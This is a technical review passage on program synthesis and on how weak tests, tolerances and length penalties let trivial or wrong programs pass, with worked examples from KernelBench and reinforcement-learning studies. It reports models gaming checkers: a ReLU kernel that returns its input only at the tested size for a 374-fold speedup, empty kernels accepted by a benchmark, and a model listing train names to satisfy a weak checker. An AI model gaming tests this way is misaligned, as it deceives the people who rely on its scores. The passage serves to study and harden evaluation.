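Designers choose a varied input distribution before seeing any program, whereas an adversarial tester looks for inputs on which a particular candidate fails. Each failure can become a new test, so a search can't settle on a trivial program just because it does well on the original tests.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

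The most thorough method uses a solver to find the failures. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, introduced it in 2006 for "sketches", which are programs with gaps that the computer fills in. The loop also works with other kinds of search:

1. Find a program that meets the specification on every test collected so far.
2. Look for any input on which this program violates the specification.
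3. If there is one, add it to the tests and return to step 1. If there is none, the program is correct.

Suppose the task is to return the larger of x and y. The specification requires the output to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The language contains 0, 1, x, y, addition and "if a > b then c else d", and the search tries short programs first.

| Tests so far | Program proposed | Counterexample | Right answer |
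|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (0, 1), (0, 2) | y | (3, 1) | 3 |
| (0, 1), (0, 2), (3, 1) | if x > y then x else y | none | |

The search tries two constants and a copied input before it reaches the correct program. The first two counterexamples have different answers, so they rule out every constant, not just 0 and 1. The program "if x > 0 then x else y" is as short as the correct one and also fits all three tests, so a search that tried it first would need another counterexample, such as (1, 2).

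Course notes from the University of Washington show the method searching 243 candidate programs for one that returns the sign of a number. The first candidate always returns 0, and the input 5 refutes it. The second handles positive numbers but returns 0 for negative ones, and −3 refutes it. The third is correct. Two counterexamples were enough because each one ruled out many programs.

Lookup tables are harder to eliminate because the search can handle each counterexample by adding a row, which could go on forever if there are infinitely many inputs. Trying short programs first prevents this, but Padhi and colleagues found that the search can still take many rounds in a rich language.

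Step 2 requires a formal specification and a solver that can reason about every input. Most programming tasks have neither, so researchers look for counterexamples by evolving inputs, generating them randomly or asking a language model for them.

### Tests that compete with programs

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved tests alongside sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers at two positions in a list and swaps them if they are out of order. A network for lists of 16 numbers is correct if it sorts all 65,536 lists of 0s and 1s of that length. An empty network is an identity function, so it passes only on the 17 of these lists that are already sorted.

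Hillis rewarded sorting networks for sorting the test lists and rewarded sets of test lists that the networks failed to sort. As the networks improved, easy tests earned less reward, so the tests shifted towards the networks' remaining weaknesses. The smallest correct network from this search had 61 comparisons, compared with 65 when the tests didn't evolve and 60 for the best network people had designed. These figures are for the best networks found, so they don't show how much a typical run improved.

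A test generator rewarded only for defeating programs can produce tests that every program fails. If a share p of the programs pass a test, it separates a share 2p(1 − p) of all pairs of programs. This share is highest when half of the programs pass and zero when none do, so a test that every program fails gives the search no direction. In reinforcement learning, such a test gives every answer in a group the same score, so the model learns nothing from it.

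Counterexample-driven genetic programming, which Krawiec, Błądek and Swan introduced in 2017, gets its tests from a solver. It starts with no tests, according to Błądek's *Machine Learning and Formal Verification for Acquisition of Knowledge* (2022). Whenever a program passes a large enough share of the tests collected so far, the solver tries to prove it correct, and any counterexample becomes a test for the whole population. A threshold of 75% did slightly better than the other settings. At that threshold, the solver also checks some programs that have already failed a test, but this gives the search more tests.

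The solver's counterexamples gave better results than random ones. On integer arithmetic, the method was still slower and less successful than two exact synthesis tools. It did better than those tools on the harder string problems, and its programs were often several times shorter than theirs in both areas.

Błądek also adapted the method to symbolic regression, where the user supplies data and requirements, such as that the formula be symmetric or never decrease. A constant formula meets both of those requirements, so the search must also take the error on the data into account. In the experiments, the best ordinary regression methods met more requirements on average, although they weren't given the requirements. The variant of Błądek's method that scored the requirements directly was more likely to meet all of them.

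Language models can write tests too, but a model may get the expected answer wrong. A test writer rewarded only for making programs fail could write a test that expects 2 + 2 to equal 5, which every correct program would fail. One solution is to have the model supply only the input and let a reference implementation calculate the answer.

Many programming tasks have no reference implementation. CURE (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write both programs and tests. A test earns reward for passing correct programs and failing incorrect ones, where a program counts as correct if it passes the dataset's existing tests. This stops the model from earning reward for made-up answers, but if the existing tests accept a wrong program, a new test that rightly rejects it loses reward.

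*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites two newer projects. For competition problems, CodeHacker generates tests that reject wrong solutions which had previously passed. The other sets a "hacker", which looks for exploits, against a "fixer", which patches a benchmark's checker until the known exploits stop working. Patching the checker could also stop tampering, which no choice of test inputs can do, but it only covers exploits the hacker finds.

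### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs, including unusual ones. It needs no solver and no model of the program's weaknesses. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) used a simple form of it for AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for competition programming. They made new inputs by slightly changing existing ones, such as raising a number or swapping two characters, and kept an input only if 30 correct solutions produced the same output.

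The new tests raised the average number per problem from about 12 to about 204. The researchers read one accepted solution for each of 50 problems and found that the share of wrong solutions fell from 62% with the original tests to 4% with the new ones. Many of the accepted solutions were still too slow to count as correct in a contest.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) did something similar for two collections of short Python problems. Their system, EvalPlus, prompts a language model for interesting inputs, varies them automatically and compares each program's outputs with those of a reference solution. It gave one collection, HumanEval, 80 times as many tests, and models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. Du and colleagues note that the added tests also changed the ranking of the models.

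A fuzzer for GPU kernels must choose array sizes that fit together. For example, two matrices can be multiplied only if the first has as many columns as the second has rows. Sarkar gives the fuzzer a schema for each operation that names the shared dimensions and lists values to try for each, including awkward ones such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025 and regular ones such as 256. A slow, high-precision program calculates the correct answers.

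This fuzzer is the stricter check that rejected all nine of Sarkar's faulty kernels, and it accepted all 15 correct ones. It can also shrink a failing input, and for one softmax kernel it reduced the input to a single row of three numbers. After Sarkar added one more faulty kernel and one more correct one, the fuzzer gave the same verdicts on five types of GPU.

These results are better evidence that the fuzzer works than that KernelBench is flawed. One faulty kernel leaves out a factor of 0.5 in GELU, so it returns 0.69 instead of 0.35 for an input of 0.5. KernelBench's tolerances would reject that error on almost any ordinary input, so the benchmark-style check that accepted this kernel must have been unusually weak. Another kernel multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of 0.01, and it would pass KernelBench if every input were positive.

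In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) re-examined an earlier project's kernels and estimated that testing only one shape and memory layout had inflated the share counted as correct by 31 percentage points.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* applies a set of targeted checks to 2,638 kernels that another project had accepted. KernelBench's method accepted 2,472 of them, but the paper's verifier rejected 1,487 of those. Only 14 kernels passed the verifier and failed KernelBench's check. With KernelBench's newer, tighter tolerances, 1,263 kernels still passed its check and failed the verifier.

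Calling all 1,487 kernels broken would overstate the result. The most common failure that doesn't depend on a tolerance is returning an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN or infinity. This matters when training a network, where NaN is often the first sign that something has gone wrong, but many users would never notice. Without the check for this failure, the share of kernels with any tolerance-independent failure falls from 39.5% to 8.7%.

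The paper also reports a manual review of 31 disputed kernels, which classified 16 as broken outright, eight as wrong by an amount that a looser tolerance would allow, and seven as outside the scope of the test. One of the broken kernels returned NaN for an ordinary input of a million. Another returned the same block of memory on every call, so a second call would overwrite the first result. Neither is a trivial program, and the paper doesn't report how many of the rejected kernels were trivial.

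### Measuring what a check misses

A check that catches nine known bugs may still miss others. Mutation analysis estimates how often a check misses faults by planting many small ones in correct programs and counting how many the check detects. Du and colleagues applied this method to KernelBench.

They started with correct kernels for 188 problems on levels 1 and 2 and used 124 fixed rules to make one small change at a time, producing 10,303 altered versions, or mutants. They removed mutants that didn't compile, duplicated another or behaved like the original, which left 8,253. For 7,384 of these they found a valid input that exposed the fault, and only these counted towards the results.

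KernelBench's five random inputs caught 6,136 and missed 1,248, or 16.9%. The rate varied widely by type of fault:

| Type of fault | Example | Detectable faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | adds instead of subtracting | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | swaps two axes | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | breaks ties differently | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | skips the end of an array | 1,735 | 22.9% |
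| Synchronisation | doesn't wait for other threads | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | keeps a running total in 16 bits | 271 | 78.6% |

The benchmark often misses boundary faults because its array sizes are regular, so the code for leftover elements never runs. It misses precision faults mostly because of its tolerance, and it is debatable whether all of them are faults. One rule, which rounds each result to 16 bits before storing it, accounts for 169 of the roughly 213 missed precision faults. That rounding normally changes a number by less than 0.05%, while the benchmark explicitly allows an error of 1%. Without this rule, the benchmark would miss about 50% of precision faults.

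The 16.9% figure could also be too low, because no available input exposed the other 869 mutants and some of them may be real faults. If all of them were, the figure would be 25.7%. The benchmark missed about 10% of the detectable faults on the median problem, but between 40% and 73% on some transposed convolutions and long sums.

Du and colleagues also applied the method to 48 complete networks, where the benchmark missed at least 17.3% of detectable faults. About 90% of the mutants of VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, survived the official tests, compared with 11% for ResNet-18, which regularly rescales its intermediate results. Two further networks could not be judged because their official 32-bit reference programs differed from high-precision versions of themselves by more than the tolerance, so even a perfect kernel could fail.

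Researchers can use the same mutants to compare improved checks. The four-distribution protocol of KernelBench-Verified detected 8.5 percentage points more faults than the official check, with 4.0 points from its extra inputs and 4.5 from its tighter tolerance. The protocol never changes array shapes, so it can't expose many of the boundary and indexing faults, however many values it tests.

### Choosing a few good inputs

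Once the researchers knew which inputs exposed which mutants, they selected inputs for each problem one at a time, always taking the one that exposed the most mutants not yet caught. To check that the selection wasn't just fitted to known mutants, they also chose inputs using half of the mutants and tested them on the other half.

| Inputs per problem | Caught, all faults | Caught, held-out faults |
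|---|---|---|
| 5 official | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

The 100% is partly a result of how mutants were counted, since a mutant was included only if some input in the collection exposed it. The held-out figures are more convincing, but the same rules produced both halves. The held-out faults therefore resemble those used for the selection, and real mistakes could be more varied.

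A good pair usually combined one ordinary random array with one aimed at a particular weakness. The random array is necessary because 90 mutants failed only on dense random data. In a mostly zero array, for example, a kernel that reads the wrong position will usually read another zero and still give the right answer.

Du and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to write many of the targeted inputs and measured how much guidance it needed. The task was to expose 1,154 mutants that had survived the official tests on 30 problems:

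| What the test writer knew | Mutants exposed |
|---|---|
| nothing (random fuzzing) | 21.6% |
| that the tests may miss subtle bugs | 42.9% |
| the types of fault and safe input sizes | 61.0% |
| the exact code changes | 57.3% |

Knowing the general types of fault helped a lot. The model produced more sets of inputs per problem in the third condition than in the fourth, so the researchers' conclusion that this knowledge helped more than seeing the code changes is uncertain.

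The study planted small errors in code that attempted the task, and trivial programs can behave quite differently. Two inputs with clearly different answers would expose a constant program and most identity functions. But a model that can see those inputs could pass by memorising only two answers per problem. The tester therefore needs to keep a fixed set of tests secret or keep producing new ones.

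### When harsh inputs reject correct programs

Fuzzers often use extreme values to provoke failures, but these can also make two correct programs disagree. For example, 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 has no effect. If the task is to sum 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, a program that adds from left to right returns 0, while one that cancels the two large numbers first returns 1. With both tolerances at 0.01, the checker would reject the first program even though its method is sound.

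Du and colleagues ran into this when they rebuilt Sarkar's fuzzer from its description, using input values whose magnitudes spanned six powers of ten. The rebuilt fuzzer detected 86.2% of the mutants but rejected correct kernels 107 times. Sarkar's own test produced no false alarms on correct kernels, so the 107 rejections are better evidence against using extreme values than against Sarkar's tool, whose main feature is varying the array sizes.

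Large numbers are much safer when they all have the same sign, because the sum then grows with its terms, and so does the relative part of the tolerance. More generally, a test generator should run every new input through a program known to be correct and discard any input on which that program fails. AlphaCode's requirement that 30 solutions agree served the same purpose.

The other approach is to calculate the tolerance from the input. *Beyond atol and rtol* starts from the fact that rounding errors in a sum depend on the size of its terms, not on the size of the result. For a sum of n terms, the likely error is roughly

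√n × u × (sum of the terms' absolute values)

times a safety factor, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For the three numbers above this gives about 21, so both answers pass. For 1,000 terms of 0.5 each it gives about 0.001, whereas KernelBench's original rule would allow an error of 5.01.

Tolerances of this kind detected 116 of 124 planted faults in 13 operations from public libraries, while each of four fixed tolerances detected between 59 and 83. The main tests produced no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. However, someone has to write, for each operation, a reference program that specifies where and how it rounds.

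### Training on leaky tests

Weak tests clearly accept wrong programs, but it is less clear how much this harms a model trained on them. Zhang studied this in an experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and criteria before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps, and repeated this with five random seeds. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from the roughly 105 extra tests per task that EvalPlus provides.

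On new tasks, the copy trained with the extra tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher (90% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.7), which is within the preregistered limit of 1.5 points for a harmless difference. But the weak tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points, so anyone relying on that score would have overestimated the model.

Most false positives came from a minority of tasks, and Zhang could predict which ones before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 tasks with at least one such program, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives by the same measure, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

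Some of the extra tests were wrong as well. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded and the extra tests had rejected, and found that only 47.6% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because an extra test rejected correct code, used an input that the task didn't allow or followed a different convention. The share of definitely wrong programs had fallen from 68.8% to 59.9% in earlier versions of the review, as the rules for excluding test errors became more complete.

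False positives were also about as common in the first training steps as later on, and they didn't increase in 800-step runs with two other small models. In 11.9% of the groups where any answer passed, every passing answer was a false positive, so training sometimes favoured wrong programs. But the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

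This seems to conflict with the experiment by Helff and colleagues, in which a weak checker led a model to list trains by name. A likely reason for the difference is that listing names works on every train task, so rewarding it on one task makes it more common on all the others, while a subtly wrong program for one Python task is rarely useful for another. If so, the most dangerous gap in a checker is one that the same shortcut can exploit on many tasks, even if each test is fairly good.

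The experiment doesn't show that weak tests are safe for larger models or longer training. It also had no speed bonus like those in kernel training.

### Proof over all inputs

A proof that two programs agree on every input rules out wrong programs that pass only because the tests missed their errors. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) does this for GPU kernels by running them on symbols instead of numbers. If one program produces (x + y)² and the other x² + 2xy + y², algebra shows that the difference is zero for all x and y. If the difference isn't zero, the tool looks for input values that give different outputs.

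Because the algebra is exact, the tool needs no error tolerance and can detect very small faults. One library kernel had to recover a variance v from the stored value r = 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a small constant. The correct formula is 1/r² − ε, but the kernel added ε instead. With ε at 0.00001, the error is 0.00002, small enough to pass most numerical tests. The tool also treats leftover memory as an unknown, so a kernel can't pass by returning a result left by an earlier program.

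Vu and Tan checked 2,408 kernels from public collections and found 82 bugs, 76 of them new. They estimate that even testing every possible input would have found only 47, because the other bugs involved problems such as small errors, leftover memory or writing outside the output array. Their tool proved 1,698 kernels equivalent to a reference without finding any sign of a bug, and couldn't run another 499. Each proof covers only particular array sizes, so a kernel with a fixed loop bound could pass at one size and fail at another.

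*RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) combines proofs with testing. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a kernel for each of KernelBench's 100 single operations and kept trying until every kernel passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the accepted kernels, for ELU and hardtanh, were empty. Both operations leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, so the kernels may have returned their input. The researchers caught them without a proof, because a count of memory accesses came to zero.

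For 14 of the other kernels, agents wrote simplified versions that matched the originals bit for bit in tests, then tried to prove that the kernel and the reference did the same calculation, and succeeded for 11. The median kernel took about 2 hours and 23 minutes and 5.7 million input tokens, which is practical for a kernel that will run in production but far too slow for scoring thousands of answers during training. The result also depends partly on testing, since only tests show that the simplified versions match the originals.

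Both tools reason about exact numbers, so they can accept inaccurate code or fail to verify usable code. Numerical tests are therefore still necessary alongside the proof. GPT-5.5's unstable variance formula is algebraically correct, so it would pass a proof of this kind despite its rounding errors. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues couldn't verify a kernel that replaced an exponential with a close approximation, although it may well be accurate enough to use.

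A wrong program can also be proved correct if the specification is too weak. If the specification for "the larger of x and y" requires only that the output equal x or y, a program that always returns x satisfies it. If it requires only that the output be at least as large as both, a program that returns |x| + |y| satisfies it. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues reduce this risk by having agents write the specification from the reference alone, without seeing the candidate, and by checking by hand that it determines the output completely.

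Even a complete specification of a program's output doesn't cover how the program obtains it, so a constant program on a collapsed task can be proved correct, as can a "new" kernel that just calls the original PyTorch operator.

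## Complexity penalties

A complexity penalty scores a program on its length as well as its output, so a longer program is preferred only if its output is enough better to offset the penalty. This works well against lookup-table programs, which grow with every example they store. But the shortest programs in almost any language are constants and the identity function, so a length penalty favours them.

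### The penalty threshold

In its usual form, the search minimises

total = loss + k × size

where size might be the number of nodes in the expression and k is the amount of loss that one more node must remove to be worth having. In the doubling task, with mean squared error as the loss, "always 4" has one node and a loss of 2.67. The program x + x has three nodes and the table of stored answers has 11, and neither has any loss.

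| k | always 4 | x + x | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.77 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 6 | 22 |

Without a penalty, the table ties with x + x. Any positive k breaks the tie in favour of x + x, but at k = 2 the constant has the lowest total. In general, the constant beats the true rule when

loss of constant + k × size of constant < loss of rule + k × size of rule

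which rearranges to

k > (loss of constant − loss of rule) / (size of rule − size of constant)

For the doubling task the threshold is 2.67/2, or about 1.33. It falls as the intended program gets longer. If the intended program had 19 nodes instead of three, the constant would score better at any k above 0.15. The threshold also depends on units. Recording the answers in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every squared error, and therefore the threshold, by 10,000, so a value of k that suits one task can be useless on another.

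If the tests can't distinguish the correct program from a shorter wrong one, no positive k is low enough to make the search prefer the correct one. Suppose the task is absolute value and no test input is negative. The programs x and "if x < 0 then −x else x" both have zero loss, so the threshold for k is zero. A search without a penalty might return either program, but any positive penalty makes it prefer x.

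### Counting everything in bits

Minimum description length (MDL) avoids the choice of k by measuring both parts of the total in bits: the length of the program and the length of the corrections to its errors. If someone already has the inputs and needs the answers, a program that predicts most of the answers is worth sending if it takes fewer bits than it saves in corrections.

An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p. If 90% of the labels in a dataset are "yes", each "yes" takes 0.152 bits and each "no" takes 3.32, averaging 0.469 bits per example. Suppose the constant program takes 5 bits to write down, while the true rule takes 60 bits and makes no errors. A lookup table for 16-bit inputs needs 17 bits per example, 16 for the input and one for the answer.

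| Examples | Constant | Rule | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | 60 | 850 |
| 118 | 60.3 | 60 | 2,006 |
| 1,000 | 474 | 60 | 17,000 |

The rule takes 55 more bits to encode than the constant but saves 0.469 bits per example, so its total description is shorter from 118 examples on. With fewer examples, MDL selects the constant, even though the rule is perfect. This threshold rises as the labels become more lopsided, reaching about 4,800 examples when 99.9% of the labels are "yes".

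The table is always longer than the raw answers sent without a program, which take one bit each. Storing only the "no" cases takes 16 bits for every tenth example, or 1.6 bits per example, which is still more than three times the number of bits the constant needs for corrections.

Counting bits can also expose a few stored exceptions, which tests on new inputs usually don't reveal. One program described earlier detected leaked letters with a sound rule but also listed eleven 16-letter identifiers for which the rule gave the wrong answer. Each identifier takes about 75 bits, so the list takes about 830, while correcting eleven errors among 500 answers takes only about 76. Even if the program stored only the first three letters of each identifier, the list would take 155 bits, and the rule without the list would still score better under MDL.

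An identity function is harder to displace. In the earlier example of a series with a correlation of 0.9, repeating the last value gave an error of 0.20 of the variance, and the best straight line reduced this only to 0.19. If the errors are normally distributed, the improvement saves ½ log₂(0.20/0.19), or about 0.037 bits per example. A line that takes 40 bits more than the program x would need about 1,080 examples to save that many bits.

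### The Occam bound

*Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) gives the best-known theoretical argument for short programs. It shows that a method which always finds a nearly shortest program that fits the examples will also predict new examples well, if it has enough examples to learn from. Kearns and Vazirani (1994) give the proof in a textbook chapter also called *Occam's Razor*.

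Call a program bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. A bad program fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If the search can choose among N programs, the chance that any bad one fits all the examples is at most N(1 − ε)^m. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

There are fewer than 2^(s+1) programs of at most s bits, so ln N is less than 0.69(s + 1). With ε and δ both at 0.05, a search limited to programs of at most 60 bits needs about 906 examples, while a limit of 5 bits reduces that to 144. With 95% confidence, any program that fits all the examples is then right on at least 95% of new inputs. For a table with 17 bits per example, each example adds about 11.8 to ln N, so no number of examples is enough. Kearns and Vazirani remark that nobody would expect such a table to predict anything.

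Finding the very shortest program is often computationally hard, so the theorem allows longer ones. If the true rule takes s bits, the search may return a program of up to s^β × m^α bits, where α must be below 1. The allowance can be expensive. By a formula in Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, a 60-bit rule needs about 1,700 examples if the program's length may not exceed 60 bits, and about 2.8 million if its length may also grow with the square root of m. (The first figure is higher than 906 because this formula is looser.)

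The guarantee covers only inputs from the same source as the examples. If a search for ReLU returns x after thousands of examples with inputs between 0 and 1, the bound correctly implies that x will almost certainly remain right for such inputs, but it does not cover negative inputs.

The theorem also supports simplicity less than its name suggests. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, points out that the proof depends only on there being few programs, not on their being short. As an example, Shalizi numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to the number of examples. Nearly all of these rules are enormously long. With 1,000 examples there are 168 of them, and the chance that any rule with an error rate of 1% or more fits every example is below 1%. Herrmann (2018), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, proves a similar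 theorem that would, by the same reasoning, justify preferring complex hypotheses.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend the original result and, according to Shalizi, call Herrmann's algorithms ill-defined. Shalizi thinks they are well defined but depend, like the original ones, on how the programs are written down. Li and colleagues had already complained that a wasteful notation needlessly worsens the bound. For program search, the bound is better when the set of candidates is small and chosen in advance. Limiting program length is a convenient way to get a small set, but that set includes the constants and the identity function.

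### Size pressure in genetic programming

Evolved programs tend to grow without getting better, which researchers call bloat. In *Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (1996), Soule, Foster and Dickinson found that programs grew indefinitely unless something constrained them, and that most of the growth was code with no effect. When they removed that code, the programs instead grew by adding code that would have had an effect if it had run, but never did. Of the two methods they compared, only a penalty on length limited the programs' size.

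Parsimony pressure is a complexity penalty that usually subtracts c × size from a program's fitness, a score where higher is better, with c setting the penalty's strength. If c is too small, programs still bloat. If it is too large, the population can converge on tiny, useless programs. Crossover, which swaps parts between parent programs, makes this convergence easier because it constantly produces single-node programs. These normally score badly and die out, but a strong penalty can let them survive.

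Soule and Foster (1998), in *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, studied why average results often get worse under parsimony pressure, a penalty on program size. They found that "failed" populations lowered the average, while other populations coped with the penalty. An average over many runs can therefore make parsimony pressure look mildly harmful when it is fine in some runs and ruinous in others. They suggest measuring the relationship between size and performance within a population as a partial sign of which kind of run it is.

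Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, recalculate the penalty in every generation:

c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)

This is the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from size. Subtracting c × size removes the part of fitness that rises or falls with size, so selection no longer pushes the average size up or down. Take three programs:

| Size | Fitness | Fitness − 0.25 × size |
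|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 | 9 | 1.5 |

The covariance is 50/3 and the variance is 200/3, so c is 0.25. If programs become parents in proportion to their fitness, the average parent size would be 22.8 without the penalty, but stays at 20 with it.

In experiments, Poli and McPhee could hold the average program size steady, or make it grow in some phases of a run and shrink in others. Holding it steady prevents the whole population from collapsing into one-node programs, since that would lower the average. But the search can still return a constant, because a constant can be the best member of a population whose average size hasn't fallen.

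A hard limit on size avoids the trade-off between size and error. A limit of 20 nodes, for instance, has room for a table of four examples but not five. Below the limit, a constant gets no bonus for being short. The limit must leave room for the intended program, whose size isn't known in advance. A common rule of thumb is to estimate the size of the smallest possible solution and add 50% to 200%.

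Some systems copy a parent unchanged into the next generation whenever its offspring exceeds the size limit. Parents close to the limit produce oversized offspring most often, so the population fills up with copies of them. Giving the oversized offspring a fitness of zero, or generating another offspring, avoids this.

### Simplifying after the search

Another way to avoid trading error for size is to shorten the program only after the search has finished. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, applied this to about 900 evolved programs that passed all their training tests on 24 introductory programming problems. Their procedure removes a random piece of a program, runs the rest on the training tests and keeps the change only if every error stays the same. It repeats this 10,000 times, which takes about as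 much computation as ten generations of evolution with a population of 1,000.

Most of the programs shrank to half their size or less. Helmuth and colleagues simplified each program 100 times with each of five variants of the method, then tested the results on unseen inputs:

| Before simplification | Wrong on unseen tests afterwards | Right on all unseen tests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| wrong on some unseen tests | 102,617 | 53,787 |
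| right on all unseen tests | 3,735 | 289,265 |

Simplification repaired about a third of the programs that had failed on unseen tests and broke just over 1% of the others, so the share that passed rose from 65% to 76%. Most of the repaired programs were small, with fewer than about 25 pieces. Most programs that stayed large still failed, and Helmuth and colleagues suspect that these contained many parts fitted to individual tests.

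This is good evidence that unnecessary code can do harm, but weaker evidence that shorter programs are always better. The variant that produced the smallest programs ranked last of the five on unseen tests, although the differences were not significant. Helmuth and colleagues also warn that the link between size and generalisation may depend on the problem type and on their programming language, Push, in which a program still runs after almost any piece is removed.

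Simplification is only as reliable as the training tests. If no test input is negative, simplifying a correct absolute-value program could delete the check for negative numbers and leave a program that just returns x. On the Double Letters problem, one evolved solution often failed on unseen inputs after simplification. In one variant, only 37 of its 100 simplified versions still passed.

### Penalising the language

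A search can restrict the language as well as program length. Padhi and colleagues found that tools often did worse when given a richer language, and proved by a counting argument that this overfitting can't be avoided in general. Suppose a function takes one of eight inputs and returns yes or no. There are 28 ways to choose two inputs and four ways to answer them, so there are 112 different sets of two examples. A set singles out a function only if it fits no other function in the language, so each set can single out at most one. A language that can express 120 functions therefore contains at least eight that no two examples can single out.

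A richer language also gives the tool more programs to search through, and Padhi and colleagues tried to separate this effect from overfitting. They compared pairs of runs in which the same tool solved the same task in two languages. The richer language was slower in 65% of the pairs. In 67% of those slower pairs, the tool needed the same number of rounds as before, which suggests that the larger search space slowed it down. In 27% of them it needed more rounds, a sign that it was proposing more wrong programs that fitted the examples. Overfitting therefore seems to explain an important minority of the slowdowns.

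Running several languages in parallel takes a lot of computing power, so they also built a version that works through all the languages in a single search. It orders the work by a rough count of the possible programs,

(number of symbols in the language)^(program size)

and tries the smallest groups first. With a language of five symbols and a richer one of ten, it would try the richer language's programs of size 2 (10² = 100) before the smaller language's programs of size 3 (5³ = 125), and those of size 4 (625) before the richer language's programs of size 3 (1,000). It never tries the same program twice. On problems from a 2018 competition, the new version solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the original tool solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

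This order fits Shalizi's point well, since it ranks groups of programs by how many there are, not just by length. It doesn't block constants, which belong to every language and come first in each. This was acceptable for Padhi and colleagues because their checker could prove a program wrong. They note that their definition of overfitting doesn't apply when the examples are the whole specification, because any program that fits them then counts as correct. But they also cite work by Inala and Singh in which trying small languages first let a tool find programs from far fewer examples, and those programs did better on unseen data.

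### Keeping the best program at each size

One can keep a list of the best program found at each size and choose from it at the end, instead of fixing k before the search. A program stays on this list, called a Pareto front, only if no program of the same size or smaller has a lower loss.

Suppose the doubling examples come from slightly inaccurate measurements, so that 1 gives 2.1, 2 gives 3.9 and 3 gives 6.0. A search that can use any numbers might end with this list:

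| Size | Program | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.54 |
| 3 | 1.99 × x | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 0.1 + 1.95 × x | 0.0050 |
| 9 | 0.6 + x × (1.35 + 0.15 × x) | 0 |

The last formula fits the measurement errors exactly. It is a lookup table in the form of a polynomial, and at nine nodes it is even shorter than the usual table. The three-node formula is a fairly easy choice from the list, because going from one node to three removes almost all of the error and further nodes remove very little. A penalty would select the same formula for any k between about 0.0011 and 1.27, so the exact value of k hardly matters. When the range is narrow, the list shows that the choice is sensitive to k, which can't be seen from a single winning program.

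No value of k would select the five-node formula on the list. It beats the three-node formula only if k is below about 0.0007, and it beats the nine-node formula only if k is above 0.00125. Someone who knows that the measuring device adds a constant offset might still want the five-node formula.

No program is smaller than a constant, so the best constant always appears on the list unless the identity function has a lower loss at the same size. That makes it easy to see how much the longer programs improve on it. If the list stops after one node because x already has no error, either the task is trivial or the tests are missing something, and someone has to look at the test inputs to find out which.

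### Length in code from language models

In evolved expressions, each node does roughly one operation. Code written by language models is much less uniform, so its length is a poor measure of how much work it does. A single PyTorch call can invoke thousands of lines of library code, so a length penalty would favour the call over a new kernel, a substitution that kernel benchmarks try to prevent.

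A program can also keep its table of answers in a separate file. In the credit-risk example described earlier, the code looked up each case in such a file, so it hardly needed to grow with the number of cases. A full count of bits would have to include the file. Length is a much better signal of memorisation when the model must write out the stored answers itself, as with the lists of eastbound trains, because the list gets longer with every train while a rule about red cars stays the same length.

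The speed bonus in kernel training can also outweigh a length penalty. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel returns its input at the tested size and computes ReLU at any other, so it is longer than a correct kernel by the length of the size check. Suppose that check takes 20 tokens. If the score is 0.3 plus the speedup, the shortcut's 374-fold speedup earns about 373 points more than a correct kernel as fast as PyTorch. The penalty would have to exceed 18 points per token to cancel that, and a correct kernel of 300 tokens would then lose more than 5,000 points. If the model left out the ReLU computation and returned the input at every size, its kernel would be shorter than a correct one, and the penalty would favour it.

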